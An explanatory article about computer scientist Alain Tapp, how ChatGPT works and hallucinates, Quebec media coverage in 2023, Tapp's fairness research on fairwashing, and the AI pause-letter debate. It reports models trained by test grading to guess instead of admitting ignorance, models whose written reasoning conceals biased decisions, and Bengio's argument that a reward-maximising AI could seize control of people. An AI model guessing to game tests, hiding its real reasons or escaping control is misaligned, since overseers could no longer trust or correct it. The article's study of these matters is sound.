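# Alain Tapp on ChatGPT and generative AI in the Quebec media, 2023

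## Who Alain Tapp is and how ChatGPT works

Alain Tapp is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who worked on quantum information and cryptography before he turned to machine learning. ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI and the best-known example of generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Through 2023, journalists, teachers, politicians and researchers in Quebec, including Tapp, argued over what ChatGPT could do and what harm it might cause.

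### From quantum information to language

Tapp describes his career on his web page. He finished a double major in mathematics and computer science at the Université de Montréal in 1993, a master's degree in cryptology there in 1995, and a doctorate in quantum information processing in 1999, under Gilles Brassard and Pierre McKenzie. The university appointed him to its department of computer science and operations research in 2001, and he has been a full professor since 2012. From 2010 to 2012 he directed an institute for quantum information.

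His later affiliations suggest a change of field. He became an associate member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal, in 2016, and of the university's laboratory for applied computational linguistics in 2018. Mila's directory entry, *Alain Tapp*, now lists him as an alumnus but gives no date for the change.

Much of Tapp's career has no bearing on ChatGPT. For years he taught younger researchers quantum information, the study of how to store, send and process information using the states of very small physical systems. In a profile of the quantum computing researcher Dave Touchette, Université de Sherbrooke names Tapp and Brassard as his supervisors in the subject. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT on Azure, Microsoft's cloud of conventional machines, not on quantum computers. Of the other interests on Tapp's page, machine learning, deep learning and natural language processing bear directly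 on how a chatbot works. The ethics of algorithms, which includes his research on fairness, concerns how such systems affect people.

Tapp's closest work to ChatGPT is a 2019 paper, *Towards Lossless Encoding of Sentences*. It is the only paper listed on the author page for Alain Tapp in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. Prato, Duchesneau and colleagues (2019) tried to compress a sentence into a single list of numbers from which a second network could rebuild it word for word. Their encoder starts with one list per word. It merges each list with the next, which turns *n* lists into *n* − 1, and repeats this until a single list remains. The decoder reverses the process. With lists of 2,048 numbers, the system rebuilt sequences of up to 40 words almost perfectly. On longer sequences it still got about 39 words right, so its accuracy fell as length increased.

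The researchers hoped that such an encoding would help build models that generate longer sentences. Their system reproduced the sentence it received, whereas ChatGPT generates a continuation of the text it receives. They also used the compressed sentences to classify text as positive or negative, with 83% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for BERT, a model ten times larger. BERT uses the Transformer, the network design that the "T" in GPT stands for. So by 2019 Tapp had published on neural networks for language. This work was close to the line of research that led to ChatGPT, though not part of it, and gave him some relevant background for explaining such systems.

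### How ChatGPT produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token. Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model reads and predicts. The network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters.

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens and gives each a number. Common words usually make one token, while rare words may need several. GPT-3, the 2020 model on which OpenAI built its later ones, learned from a dataset of 500 billion tokens, according to *Higher Education in the age of AI*, an article in The Tribune, a student newspaper at McGill University. Most of this text came from the web. According to USC CSCI 467, a machine learning course at the University of Southern California, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. The course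 also describes one way of cleaning the data, in which a separate program learns to tell random web pages from pages of known good quality, and engineers drop the pages with low scores.

Training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that after "La capitale du Québec est" a model gives "Québec" a probability of 0.90, "Montréal" 0.06, and all other tokens together 0.04. (These figures are invented, and the example treats each city's name as one token.) The training program computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text. If the text went on with "Québec", the penalty is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11; if it went on with "Montréal", it is −ln 0.06, or about 2.81. The program then shifts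 all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.

A web page that gets the capital wrong moves the parameters towards "Montréal" just as a correct page moves them towards "Québec", because the calculation does not take into account whether the text is true. The model ends up favouring the right answer because it is much more common in the text.

A model fresh from this training is not yet a useful assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with four more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the remedy that OpenAI later reused for ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

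1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 requests.
2. The contractors ranked several answers by the model to the same request. From the rankings, which covered about 33,000 requests, the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model produced answers to another 31,000 requests, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

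The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, the InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the method fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general. The training requests were mostly in English, but InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which is relevant here because ChatGPT became popular in French-speaking Quebec.

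OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. It added conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's, then did the ranking and adjustment much as before.

When someone types a question, the parameters no longer change. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. It adds that token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the answer.

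In the example about Quebec's capital, the model draws "Québec" 90 times in 100 and "Montréal" about 6 times in 100. The remaining 4 need not be errors, since "la", as in "la ville de Québec", could begin a correct answer. Somebody who tried once would probably see the right city, but somebody who tried ten times would have about a 46% chance of seeing "Montréal" at least once (1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46). Once "Montréal" is in the text, every later token depends on it, so the answer may go on to describe Montreal fluently as the seat of government.

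The software could always take the most probable token, which would remove the error in this example. As a compromise, developers often use a setting called temperature to favor the likelier tokens more strongly in the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of "Québec" over "Montréal" rise from 15 to 1 to 225 to 1. Neither method helps when the model gives a wrong token the highest probability.

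### Hallucination

"La capitale du Québec est Montréal" is an example of a hallucination, a fluent statement by a language model that is false or invented. The grammar is correct and the tone is the same as in a true answer, so a reader who does not already know the capital cannot tell from the sentence that it is false.

An unlucky draw is only one cause of wrong answers, and probably not the most important. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Quebec's capital appears in countless documents, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear in one or none, and it can't be worked out from a pattern. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that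 has had only the first stage of training can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The general argument compares writing with marking. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of plausible errors, and use the language model as the marker: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

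error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in marking) − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Take a birthday that the training text never mentions, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There is one valid date and there are 364 errors. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the marker rejects all of them, including the right one. As the right date makes up half the test, the marker is wrong half the time, and δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%, which is just what one would expect from picking a date at random.

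This argument assumes error-free training text, so cleaner data would not get rid of the problem. It also doesn't depend on the model producing one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues make this point explicitly in response to the popular view of a language model as mere autocomplete. They note that people also speak one word after another, and they attribute the errors to fitting a model to the patterns of language at all. The autocomplete view is therefore a fair description of how the model produces text, but it doesn't explain well why some of that text is false.

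A model could still avoid the error by answering "I don't know", and later training could in principle teach it to. On their account, the way developers grade models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in 365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to do well on such tests are training it to guess.

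Other researchers attribute hallucination to different causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable language models seem to their users, collects the main explanations. It cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, though the proof doesn't establish how often a model fails on the questions people ask. It also cites evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, which would make training on human feedback itself a source of error. The paper also mentions the more hopeful finding that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

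### The release

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. In its announcement, the company warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI said this would be hard to fix because training on human feedback had no source of truth to check answers against, and a more cautious model refused questions it could have answered correctly. Demonstrations written by people were also flawed, it said, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, not on what the person writing the demonstration knows.

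The warning did little to slow public interest. *ChatGPT, qu'es-tu?* (Houle, 2023), a research note for Quebec's National Assembly, cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users two months after the launch. *L'éducation supérieure à l'ère de l'IA générative* (Anctil, 2023), written for Quebec college teachers, credits this one application with making generative AI a major news subject in 2023.

Universities quickly offered the press experts who could comment. McGill University's *Expert* (2023), a notice of 18 January, put forward Andrew Piper, a professor of languages and literatures who wanted teachers to work with ChatGPT rather than ban it. *Sciences et dissonances*, a study by Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues based on interviews with AI researchers across Canada, reports that ChatGPT's launch shook whole research communities and that computer scientists debated questions such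 as whether AI endangered civilisation in social and traditional media. Many of the researchers interviewed thought the public knew little about what these systems could really do, and several partly blamed sensational coverage.

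## How ChatGPT was explained to Quebec audiences, and Tapp's part in it

A search for Tapp's name alongside Radio-Canada, La Presse, Le Journal de Montréal, TVA, L'actualité and Québec Science found no interview with him about ChatGPT, but it did not cover Le Devoir, QUB or 98.5. It is therefore unknown how he explained the system to the public, what he thought it could do and which harms, if any, he named.

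Other people's explanations are easier to find than Tapp's. The Université du Québec en Outaouais (UQO) keeps a list of press items on reactions to AI and worries about it. The earliest date from 2022, so from the first weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and include a Le Devoir headline about "une onde de choc" (a shock wave) in teaching. None of the titles mentions Tapp. In one item, from a fact-checking column at the Agence Science-Presse, K. Couillard examined whether the words usually used for AI give the illusion that it has human attributes, and concluded "Vrai" (true). The explanations that Quebecers received in 2023 support that conclusion.

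### Accounts of the mechanism

Houle's study for the National Assembly, dated 26 April 2023, gives one of the fuller accounts. She began by asking the free version of the chatbot the question in her title, "ChatGPT, what are you?" The answer, generated on 16 March, described a program designed to "comprendre le langage naturel" (understand natural language), with a general understanding of language and the world, but unable to think or feel as a human does. The answer demonstrates ChatGPT's fluency well but is weak evidence about how it works, because the model produced those sentences the way it produces any others, and OpenAI's training on human preferences had probably shaped how it answers such questions. This is as true of what the answer said about ChatGPT's limits as of what it said about its abilities.

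Houle's own description is more useful. She wrote that the model "se nourrit de données textuelles" (feeds on textual data) to predict words and then sentences in a given context. She is right about prediction, but the model has no separate stage for sentences. It builds them one token at a time.

She is less reliable on parameters. She gave GPT-3's parameter count and the size of its training text, 570 gigabytes, but later listed the "nombreux paramètres" alongside human feedback as means of curbing disinformation. In French as in English, a parameter can also be a setting that somebody chooses, and she seems to have confused the two senses. Nobody sets a language model's parameters one by one, and none of them is there specifically to prevent falsehoods.

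The explanation in the local newspaper Courrier Laval was even less accurate. It said that the AI condenses all the information "programmées dans son système" (programmed into its system) and formulates new answers to each question. The paper was explaining why plagiarism software such as Compilatio, which some college teachers used, could not spot text from ChatGPT. That conclusion is reasonable, since software that looks for copied passages will find few in newly generated text. But a reader who imagines a store of programmed facts will expect each error to be a bad entry that an engineer could find and correct. When a model sometimes gives Montreal as Quebec's capital, the error comes from a probability that depends on a great many parameters at once, so there is no such entry to correct.

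Houle also wrote that users' questions "nourrissent l'algorithme" (feed the algorithm), and that OpenAI kept ChatGPT free so it could keep learning in a real setting. A company can use conversations in later rounds of training, but the model's parameters stay fixed during the conversation itself, so a user who corrects a mistake does not teach the system anything that benefits the next user. Michel Lejeune, a sociologist at the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS), a Montreal engineering school, gave a compatible but more commercial reason for the free access in the ÉTS interview *ChatGPT and Cars*. He said it put OpenAI ahead of its competitors, attracted investors and let the public discover weaknesses and uses that the company had not thought of.

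ChatGPT does appear to learn within a single conversation. ENAP, Quebec's school of public administration, explained this in a fact sheet by saying that ChatGPT "se souvient" (remembers) the conversation and can adapt its answers to it. Houle used the same idea. The word "remembers" is harmless as long as the reader knows that the software gives the model the text of the earlier exchange again with each new question.

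Houle compared human feedback to positive reinforcement, which fits the scoring of answers fairly well. She also called it a step of "validation humaine" (human validation), which could suggest that a person checks each answer a user receives, but the contractors' work ended with training. ENAP said instead that ChatGPT "veut plaire" (wants to please) as many people as possible. This is wrong if taken literally, because a model can favour highly scored answers without wanting anything. It may still be more useful than Houle's description to a civil servant deciding how far to trust an answer, because the training rewarded what people preferred, and people sometimes prefer a wrong answer.

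### Accounts of the errors

Houle said that ChatGPT, unlike a human being, cannot tell true from false, and she gave two reasons, both of which hold up. A claim repeated often enough in the training text can enter the model however absurd it is, so ChatGPT might state a false story as fact if it went viral and many outlets repeated it. ChatGPT may also distort a niche subject because there is so little text about it. The first reason is the case of the web page with the wrong capital, repeated across many pages. The second is close to what Kalai and colleagues later proved about facts that appear only once.

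Her example of a niche was Quebec culture, and she cited a March 2023 Journal de Québec article on ChatGPT's mistakes about Charlotte Cardin, Céline Dion, Xavier Dolan and Denis Villeneuve. Dion and Villeneuve are famous well beyond Quebec, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the mistakes, unless they concerned parts of the artists' careers that only Quebec media covered. The example still shows why a French-speaking public had reason to be more careful than the American public, for whom most of the early demonstrations were written.

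Houle also warned that ChatGPT's information stopped in 2021. In February 2023, a similar system in Microsoft's Bing search engine had kept stating that the year was 2022. She added that rewording a question could change the answer, and that ChatGPT tended to guess what an unclear question meant when it should have asked for clarification.

ENAP put more emphasis on how users word their requests. According to its fact sheet, the quality of an answer depends largely on the request, and so in part on the user's competence. This is useful advice, but it leaves out that the model chooses words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. It also puts too much of the blame on users, who cannot get the model to supply a fact that was missing from its training data.

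ENAP warned about ChatGPT's references, and so did Jean-Luc Martel, Richard Arsenault and François Brissette, professors of construction engineering at ÉTS. In *ChatGPT*, an undated ÉTS article that seems to have appeared in early 2023, the three cautioned that the chatbot may invent bibliographic references. They did not explain why, but the way the model works suggests a reason. References have a very regular form (surname, year, title, journal), so a model can fill each place with something likely even when no such article exists. Because readers can easily check a reference, as the engineers pointed out, invented references are among the less dangerous kinds of hallucination. An invented explanation takes more work to catch. Someone who reads texts for a living told Courrier Laval that ChatGPT asserts everything "avec conviction", even when the information is wrong.

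The engineers argued that ChatGPT could find the correct approach to a typical engineering problem, but that it "cannot compute" and its numerical answers were usually wrong. They attributed this to its focus on language.

For example, the product of 4,738 and 291 is 1,378,758. The final 8 is easy, since 8 times 1 is 8, and rounding gives a fair idea of the opening digits. The middle digits depend on carrying from one column to the next, and a model that writes its answer straight out, from left to right, has to produce them before it has written down any of that working. The wrong answer 1,379,458 looks just as plausible as text. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gets each digit right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets all seven right about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), and in a problem that needs ten such products, it gets all ten right only about 3% of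 the time. A student could therefore see a sound method and confident prose with a wrong result, which is the pattern the professors described.

Language models often get arithmetic wrong, but "cannot compute" overstates the problem. A language model can reduce these errors by writing out the intermediate steps, which keeps the carried digits available for later steps. It can also write a short program and have an ordinary computer do the arithmetic.

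### Tutors, calculators and cars

Few of the people explaining ChatGPT appear to have worked on language models. Houle is a research analyst, and the ÉTS contributors were construction engineers and sociologists. Marchildon, Boine and colleagues wrote largely from philosophy, ethics and law in *Un an après l'arrivée de ChatGPT*, a set of reflections from Obvia, an observatory on the social effects of AI. This may be why the explanations relied so much on comparisons with familiar things.

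The engineers at ÉTS compared ChatGPT to a tutor that could produce extra exercises with detailed solutions, suited to each student, and help when the teaching staff had no time. But they also warned that its numerical answers are usually wrong, which makes it a poor source of worked solutions in engineering. They therefore asked professors to make sure the exercises and solutions had no errors, which uses up some of the time the tutor was supposed to save. The comparison works better for their other example, rewriting and correcting prose, where they found ChatGPT impressive and where a student can often judge the result by reading it.

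They also compared it to Google and thought it more user-friendly for a tailored search. But unlike a search engine, which returns pages written by people the reader can identify, ChatGPT in early 2023 generated new text and, as Houle pointed out, cited no sources for it.

Éric Francoeur, one of ÉTS's sociologists, recalled that Socrates opposed writing because it would weaken memory, and that ÉTS itself had long debated whether to allow symbolic calculators, which manipulate algebra as well as numbers, in class. Mathematics courses now use them under supervision. These examples are a fair reminder that teachers have raised false alarms before, but they are a misleading guide to ChatGPT, because a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input, and that answer is almost always right. Besides worrying about what students stop practising, as they do with calculators, schools that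 allow ChatGPT have to worry about whether its answers are true.

Francoeur also compared ChatGPT with the car, to explain its possible effects on society rather than how it works. He argued that sprawl and congestion came partly from the institutions that grew up around the car, including governments that gave in to the car lobby and built roads. On this view, the effects of ChatGPT would depend heavily on what schools, companies and legislators did with it. Lejeune, for example, had already encouraged his students to use ChatGPT for a semester project, and he reported that it helped them learn and that they understood its limits. One teacher's impression of his own class is weak evidence, and Lejeune himself wanted research to settle whether the tool harmed learning.

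Houle ended by arguing that people should see AI as "un prolongement de la pensée humaine" (an extension of human thought), not as an autonomous object. She drew on Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and who argues that machines should augment people. This idea supported her view that AI would mostly change jobs, not remove them. She cited estimates that 10.6% of Canadian employment was automatable and that automation could significantly alter another 29.1%, with the greatest risk in jobs whose tasks translate easily into programming rules. That criterion suits older software better than ChatGPT, which learned to write without programmed rules for writing.

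In December 2023, *L'intelligence artificielle générative à la Bibliothèque de l'Assemblée nationale* (Houle, Lanouette and Boucher-Lafleur, 2023) presented a case study of how the library's staff might use ChatGPT in their work.

### The 2023 limits in late 2026

Some of the limits already looked temporary in April 2023. Houle reported that ChatGPT had done respectably on most questions in a set of American medical licensing exams and had scored above average on an MBA exam. GPT-4, released that March, placed in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had placed in the bottom 10%. She added that GPT-4 still tended to make the same kinds of mistake.

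The claim that such systems cannot compute has held up worst. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct. A proof must be at least as free of errors as an engineering calculation. If a model wrote 17 million lines in one pass and averaged one fatal mistake per million lines, the chance of a flawless text would be about 1 in 24 million.

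The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty step, so the model can try again until the step passes, and only the version that passes counts. OpenAI said in 2022 that its training had no source of truth to check answers against, but formal mathematics has one. Houle's statement that ChatGPT cannot tell true from false therefore needs a qualification that would have been hard to foresee in 2023. Where a program can test the answer, the model and the program together can sort true from false very well, even if the model cannot do so alone.

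Her image of an extension of human thought only partly fits this case. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

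Both weaknesses that Houle described affect questions about how and where to vote, because the rules change over time and the details for any one place may appear in very few documents. No program like Lean can certify the address of a polling station. Houle's advice to check the chatbot's answers still applied in 2026, and a voter would have needed to consult the election office.

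## Which harms should come first: Tapp's research and the Quebec debate

Tapp co-wrote two papers on discrimination by models that make decisions about people. Both date from 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. The models in them produce yes-or-no answers, such as whether a person earns enough or will reoffend, and don't generate text. Both papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much of the work was Tapp's.

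### A fair explanation of an unfair model

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) began with a loophole in European data protection law, which had started to require explanations of automated decisions without saying what made an explanation valid. A company whose model treats women worse could answer complaints by presenting a simpler, fairer-looking model as a summary of the real one. The researchers named this fairwashing, which means making an unfair algorithm look fair by giving a misleading explanation of its decisions.

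Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. When women complain, the bank gives them a short list of rules and says this is how the model decides. The rules refuse 10 men the model approved and approve 10 women it refused, so under the rules 50 men and 40 women would be approved. The rules match the model on 90% of the 200 decisions and reduce the apparent gap from 30 percentage points to 10, but no additional women receive loans.

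The team's program, LaundryML, finds such explanations automatically. It searches through rule lists, series of if-then rules that apply in order until one fits, and gives each list a score, where lower is better:

(1 − β) × mismatch + β × gap + λ × *K*

The mismatch is the share of decisions on which the rules and the model differ, the gap is the difference in approval rates between the two groups, and *K* is the number of rules. Whoever runs the program chooses β and λ. Ignoring length, a perfect copy of the bank's model has no mismatch and a gap of 0.30, so it scores 0.30β. The misleading rules score 0.10 whatever β is, so they beat the perfect copy when β exceeds one third. The bank could even switch 15 decisions in each group, show 45 approvals in each, and still match the model 85% of the time.

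The researchers tested this on two datasets, training a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on each to stand in for the company's hidden model. One dataset, Adult Income, contains 1994 census records for 32,561 Americans and is used to predict who earned more than $50,000. Among the people assumed to be demanding an explanation, the rates at which the model predicted high income for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best rule list had a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the model on 90.8% of decisions. FairML, an auditing tool that ranks attributes by their influence on a model, placed gender second for the hidden model and last for the rule list.

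The other dataset covers 6,167 offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The racial gap fell from 17 points to 8, but the explanation agreed with only 74.8% of the decisions, which might well make an auditor suspicious.

Explaining one refusal at a time was easier. For each of 2,634 women in the census data, the program only needed rules that gave her the same answer as the model and looked fair among people similar to her. At the highest setting of β, it found rules with no gap for each woman.

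### What auditors can detect

The 2019 explanations fitted slightly less well on people outside the complaining group, which might have helped auditors detect fairwashing. A follow-up without Tapp, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), largely ruled this out. Across four datasets and several kinds of hidden model, it produced explanations that were less than half as unfair as the model but still matched more than 92% of the model's decisions on the census data and more than 81% on the Florida data. The explanations worked about as well on new people, and on models they were not built to explain.

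A good match therefore proves little, and the bank example shows why. An honest summary makes mistakes too. Say it wrongly refuses 10% of the people the bank approved and wrongly approves 10% of those it refused, men and women alike:

| | Bank's model | Honest rules | Misleading rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved, of 100 | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| Women approved, of 100 | 30 | 34 | 40 |
| Visible gap, in points | 30 | 24 | 10 |
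| Decisions matched | | 90% | 90% |

Even the honest rules understate the gap. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that an imperfect explanation makes an unfair model look fairer than it is, even when the explanation errs equally often in both groups, so an auditor can't treat every understated gap as fraud.

The mistakes are more revealing. Among people the bank refused, the honest rules approve 10% of both men and women, while the misleading rules approve none of the men and 14% of the women. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector, FRAUD-Detect, that measures this kind of imbalance. In their tests, a company that knew about the detector and tried to evade it could not bring the visible gap below 10 points.

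FRAUD-Detect relies on the decisions that real customers received. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show is in a much weaker position, because the company can run a fairer model for the audit and keep the unfair one for its customers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, proved that an auditor cannot detect this substitution from the company's audit interface alone. With a second source that the company did not control, they caught the manipulation 70% of the time, using 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries. The second source could be imperfect, as they inferred people's gender from their names and were right 94.2% of the time.

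A company can also pass an honest audit and switch models afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much the company could then widen the gap in approval rates if the new model had to agree with the old one only on the people the auditor checked. If an auditor certifies a model that approves 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the company could later widen the gap by approving the 50 refused men and refusing the 40 approved women, 90 changes in all. An auditor who checks 50 people, chosen as well as possible, blocks 50 of those changes, but the other 40 are enough to raise the gap from 10 percentage points to 50. This worst case assumes the company can fit any model it likes, and the manipulation was smaller in the experiments.

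A language model's explanation can mislead even when nobody intends it to. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a hiring test in which a model gave Black and female candidates interview rates 10 to 11% higher. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the demographic signal changed, yet the model's written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025), Rajwal, Garg and colleagues measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models and found that bias in the reasoning steps was not highly correlated with bias in the answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6. Someone who asks a chatbot to justify its choice of candidate may get an explanation that sounds fair but is a poor guide to how it chose.

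### Removing the sensitive attribute from the data

Tapp's other paper describes a method meant to prevent discrimination at an earlier stage. Deleting the gender column from a dataset does not hide gender, because other columns (occupation, or whether someone is a "husband") reveal it. In *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing*, Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues (2019) trained two neural networks against each other. The first, the sanitizer, alters people's profiles, and the second predicts the sensitive attribute from the altered profiles. The training rewards the sanitizer for making that prediction less accurate and penalises it for every change it makes. The method, called GANSan, also appeared in a journal version, *Local Data Debiasing for Fairness Based on Generative Adversarial Training* (Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues, 2021). One use the researchers envisioned was an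 app that would let job applicants clean their own profiles before sending them.

Early versions of the sanitizer turned every profile into the same one, which protected everyone perfectly but made the data useless. The team fixed this by evaluating the sanitizer on each attribute separately.

To measure success, the researchers averaged the guesser's error rates for the two groups. Plain accuracy would mislead because men make up about two thirds of the census data, so a program that always answers "man" is right two thirds of the time. Its average error is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. On the original census data, outside classifiers not used in the training had an average error of 0.14 to 0.18. After sanitizing, their error rose to between 0.47 and 0.48, close to pure guessing. German Credit has only 1,000 loan applicants, and the attribute to hide was being young. On that sanitized data,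 the best outside classifier still had an average error of 0.32.

The effect on decisions depends on the measure. When people sanitized their profiles and submitted them to an existing income classifier, the gap between men and women in favourable predictions fell from 17 points to 3.5, while accuracy fell only from 86% to 83%. But among people who actually earned more than $50,000, the gap between the shares of men and women correctly classified as high earners grew from 8 points to 15, which a qualified applicant could reasonably consider a step backwards.

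Changes that are small on average can also be large for one person. In the worst case the researchers report, the sanitizer turned a 42-year-old divorced Black state employee from Jamaica with a doctorate into a 49-year-old married white man from Peru with a bachelor's degree.

They admitted that a stronger classifier than theirs might still recover the hidden attribute, as has happened with similar methods. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, tested eight methods of hiding a sensitive attribute by running automated searches for the classifier best able to recover it. Several methods leaked the attribute, including one that, like GANSan, trains two networks against each other. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem with adversarial training.

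Cerrato and colleagues also give a reason, proving that a network removes no information if it uses no randomness and turns any two different people into two different outputs, however well it scrambles the information. The methods that held up in their tests used randomness or coarse rounding. GANSan adds random noise to its input, so the proof does not cover it. Cerrato and colleagues did not test GANSan, and it is not known whether it would hold up under the same search.

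Tapp worked on discrimination in both papers, but neither compares it with other dangers of AI, so they don't show whether he thought it should come first.

### The pause letter and its critics

In the spring of 2023, people in Quebec began to argue publicly about which harms of AI should be addressed first. On 29 March, Mila (2023) announced that its founder and scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter started by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to develop protocols for making such systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

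Mila said several hundred people had signed and named Bengio and six others, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Tapp is not among those seven, so it is unclear whether he signed. Two days later, the Montreal research institute IVADO backed the pause in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and said that several of its leaders had signed, without naming them. IVADO's support was not entirely independent, since Bengio was also its scientific director, according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024).

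That profile describes Bengio as having called for "a complete halt to research", which overstates the letter, since its proposal would not have affected smaller systems or most research. The profile's account of his reasoning is more useful. He argued that a system built to maximise its rewards does best by taking control of whatever affects them, including people. He compared it to a trained grizzly bear that becomes clever enough to leave its cage and take the fish. The argument does not depend on the machine being conscious. He thought superhuman AI might arrive within two decades or even a few years, and that nobody could predict when. If so, a government that waits for proof will probably start too late, because laws take years to write.

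Fenwick McKelvey, a communication researcher at Concordia University in Montreal, criticized the press. CSDC (2023), a research centre on democratic citizenship, lists two of his articles from that April. In Le Devoir he wrote that debates on AI "doivent se fonder sur la réalité" (must be based on reality), and his piece in The Conversation ran under a headline blaming news coverage for reflecting "business and government hype". There is a strong case for that complaint. If reporters get their account of AI mainly from the people who build and fund it, readers hear about its promise and its dangers from the same source. Warning that a product may become too powerful also helps to promote it, while people refused a loan by an algorithm have no press office to bring their case to reporters.

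In July, Guillaume Lajoie, a mathematician at the Université de Montréal, made a related case in an essay he co-wrote for the American magazine Noema. His author page there, *Guillaume Lajoie*, summarizes the argument that focusing on human extinction in a distant future may keep people from dealing with the damage AI does to society now. Lajoie was a core member of Mila, so there was disagreement within Bengio's own institute.

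The official opposition in Quebec's National Assembly did not take a side on this. After meeting Mila's researchers on 12 April, the Liberal innovation critic Frédéric Beauchemin called for a national public discussion of AI's future. In the Parti libéral du Québec's *Déclaration du porte-parole de l'opposition officielle en matière d'innovation* (2023), he asked the government to let Quebecers "voir, entendre et comprendre" (see, hear and understand) what developing the technology involved. Probably the best argument for his proposal is that researchers can estimate how likely a harm is, but weighing a lost job against a small chance of catastrophe is a political question. A debate would still have had to start from somebody's account of the risks, and McKelvey objected to who supplied it.

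### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Bengio and his critics could agree on nearly every harm. According to University Affairs, he lists disinformation, fraud, surveillance and systemic discrimination alongside loss of control. The main disagreement is over whether focusing on future loss of control takes attention, money and political time away from present harms.

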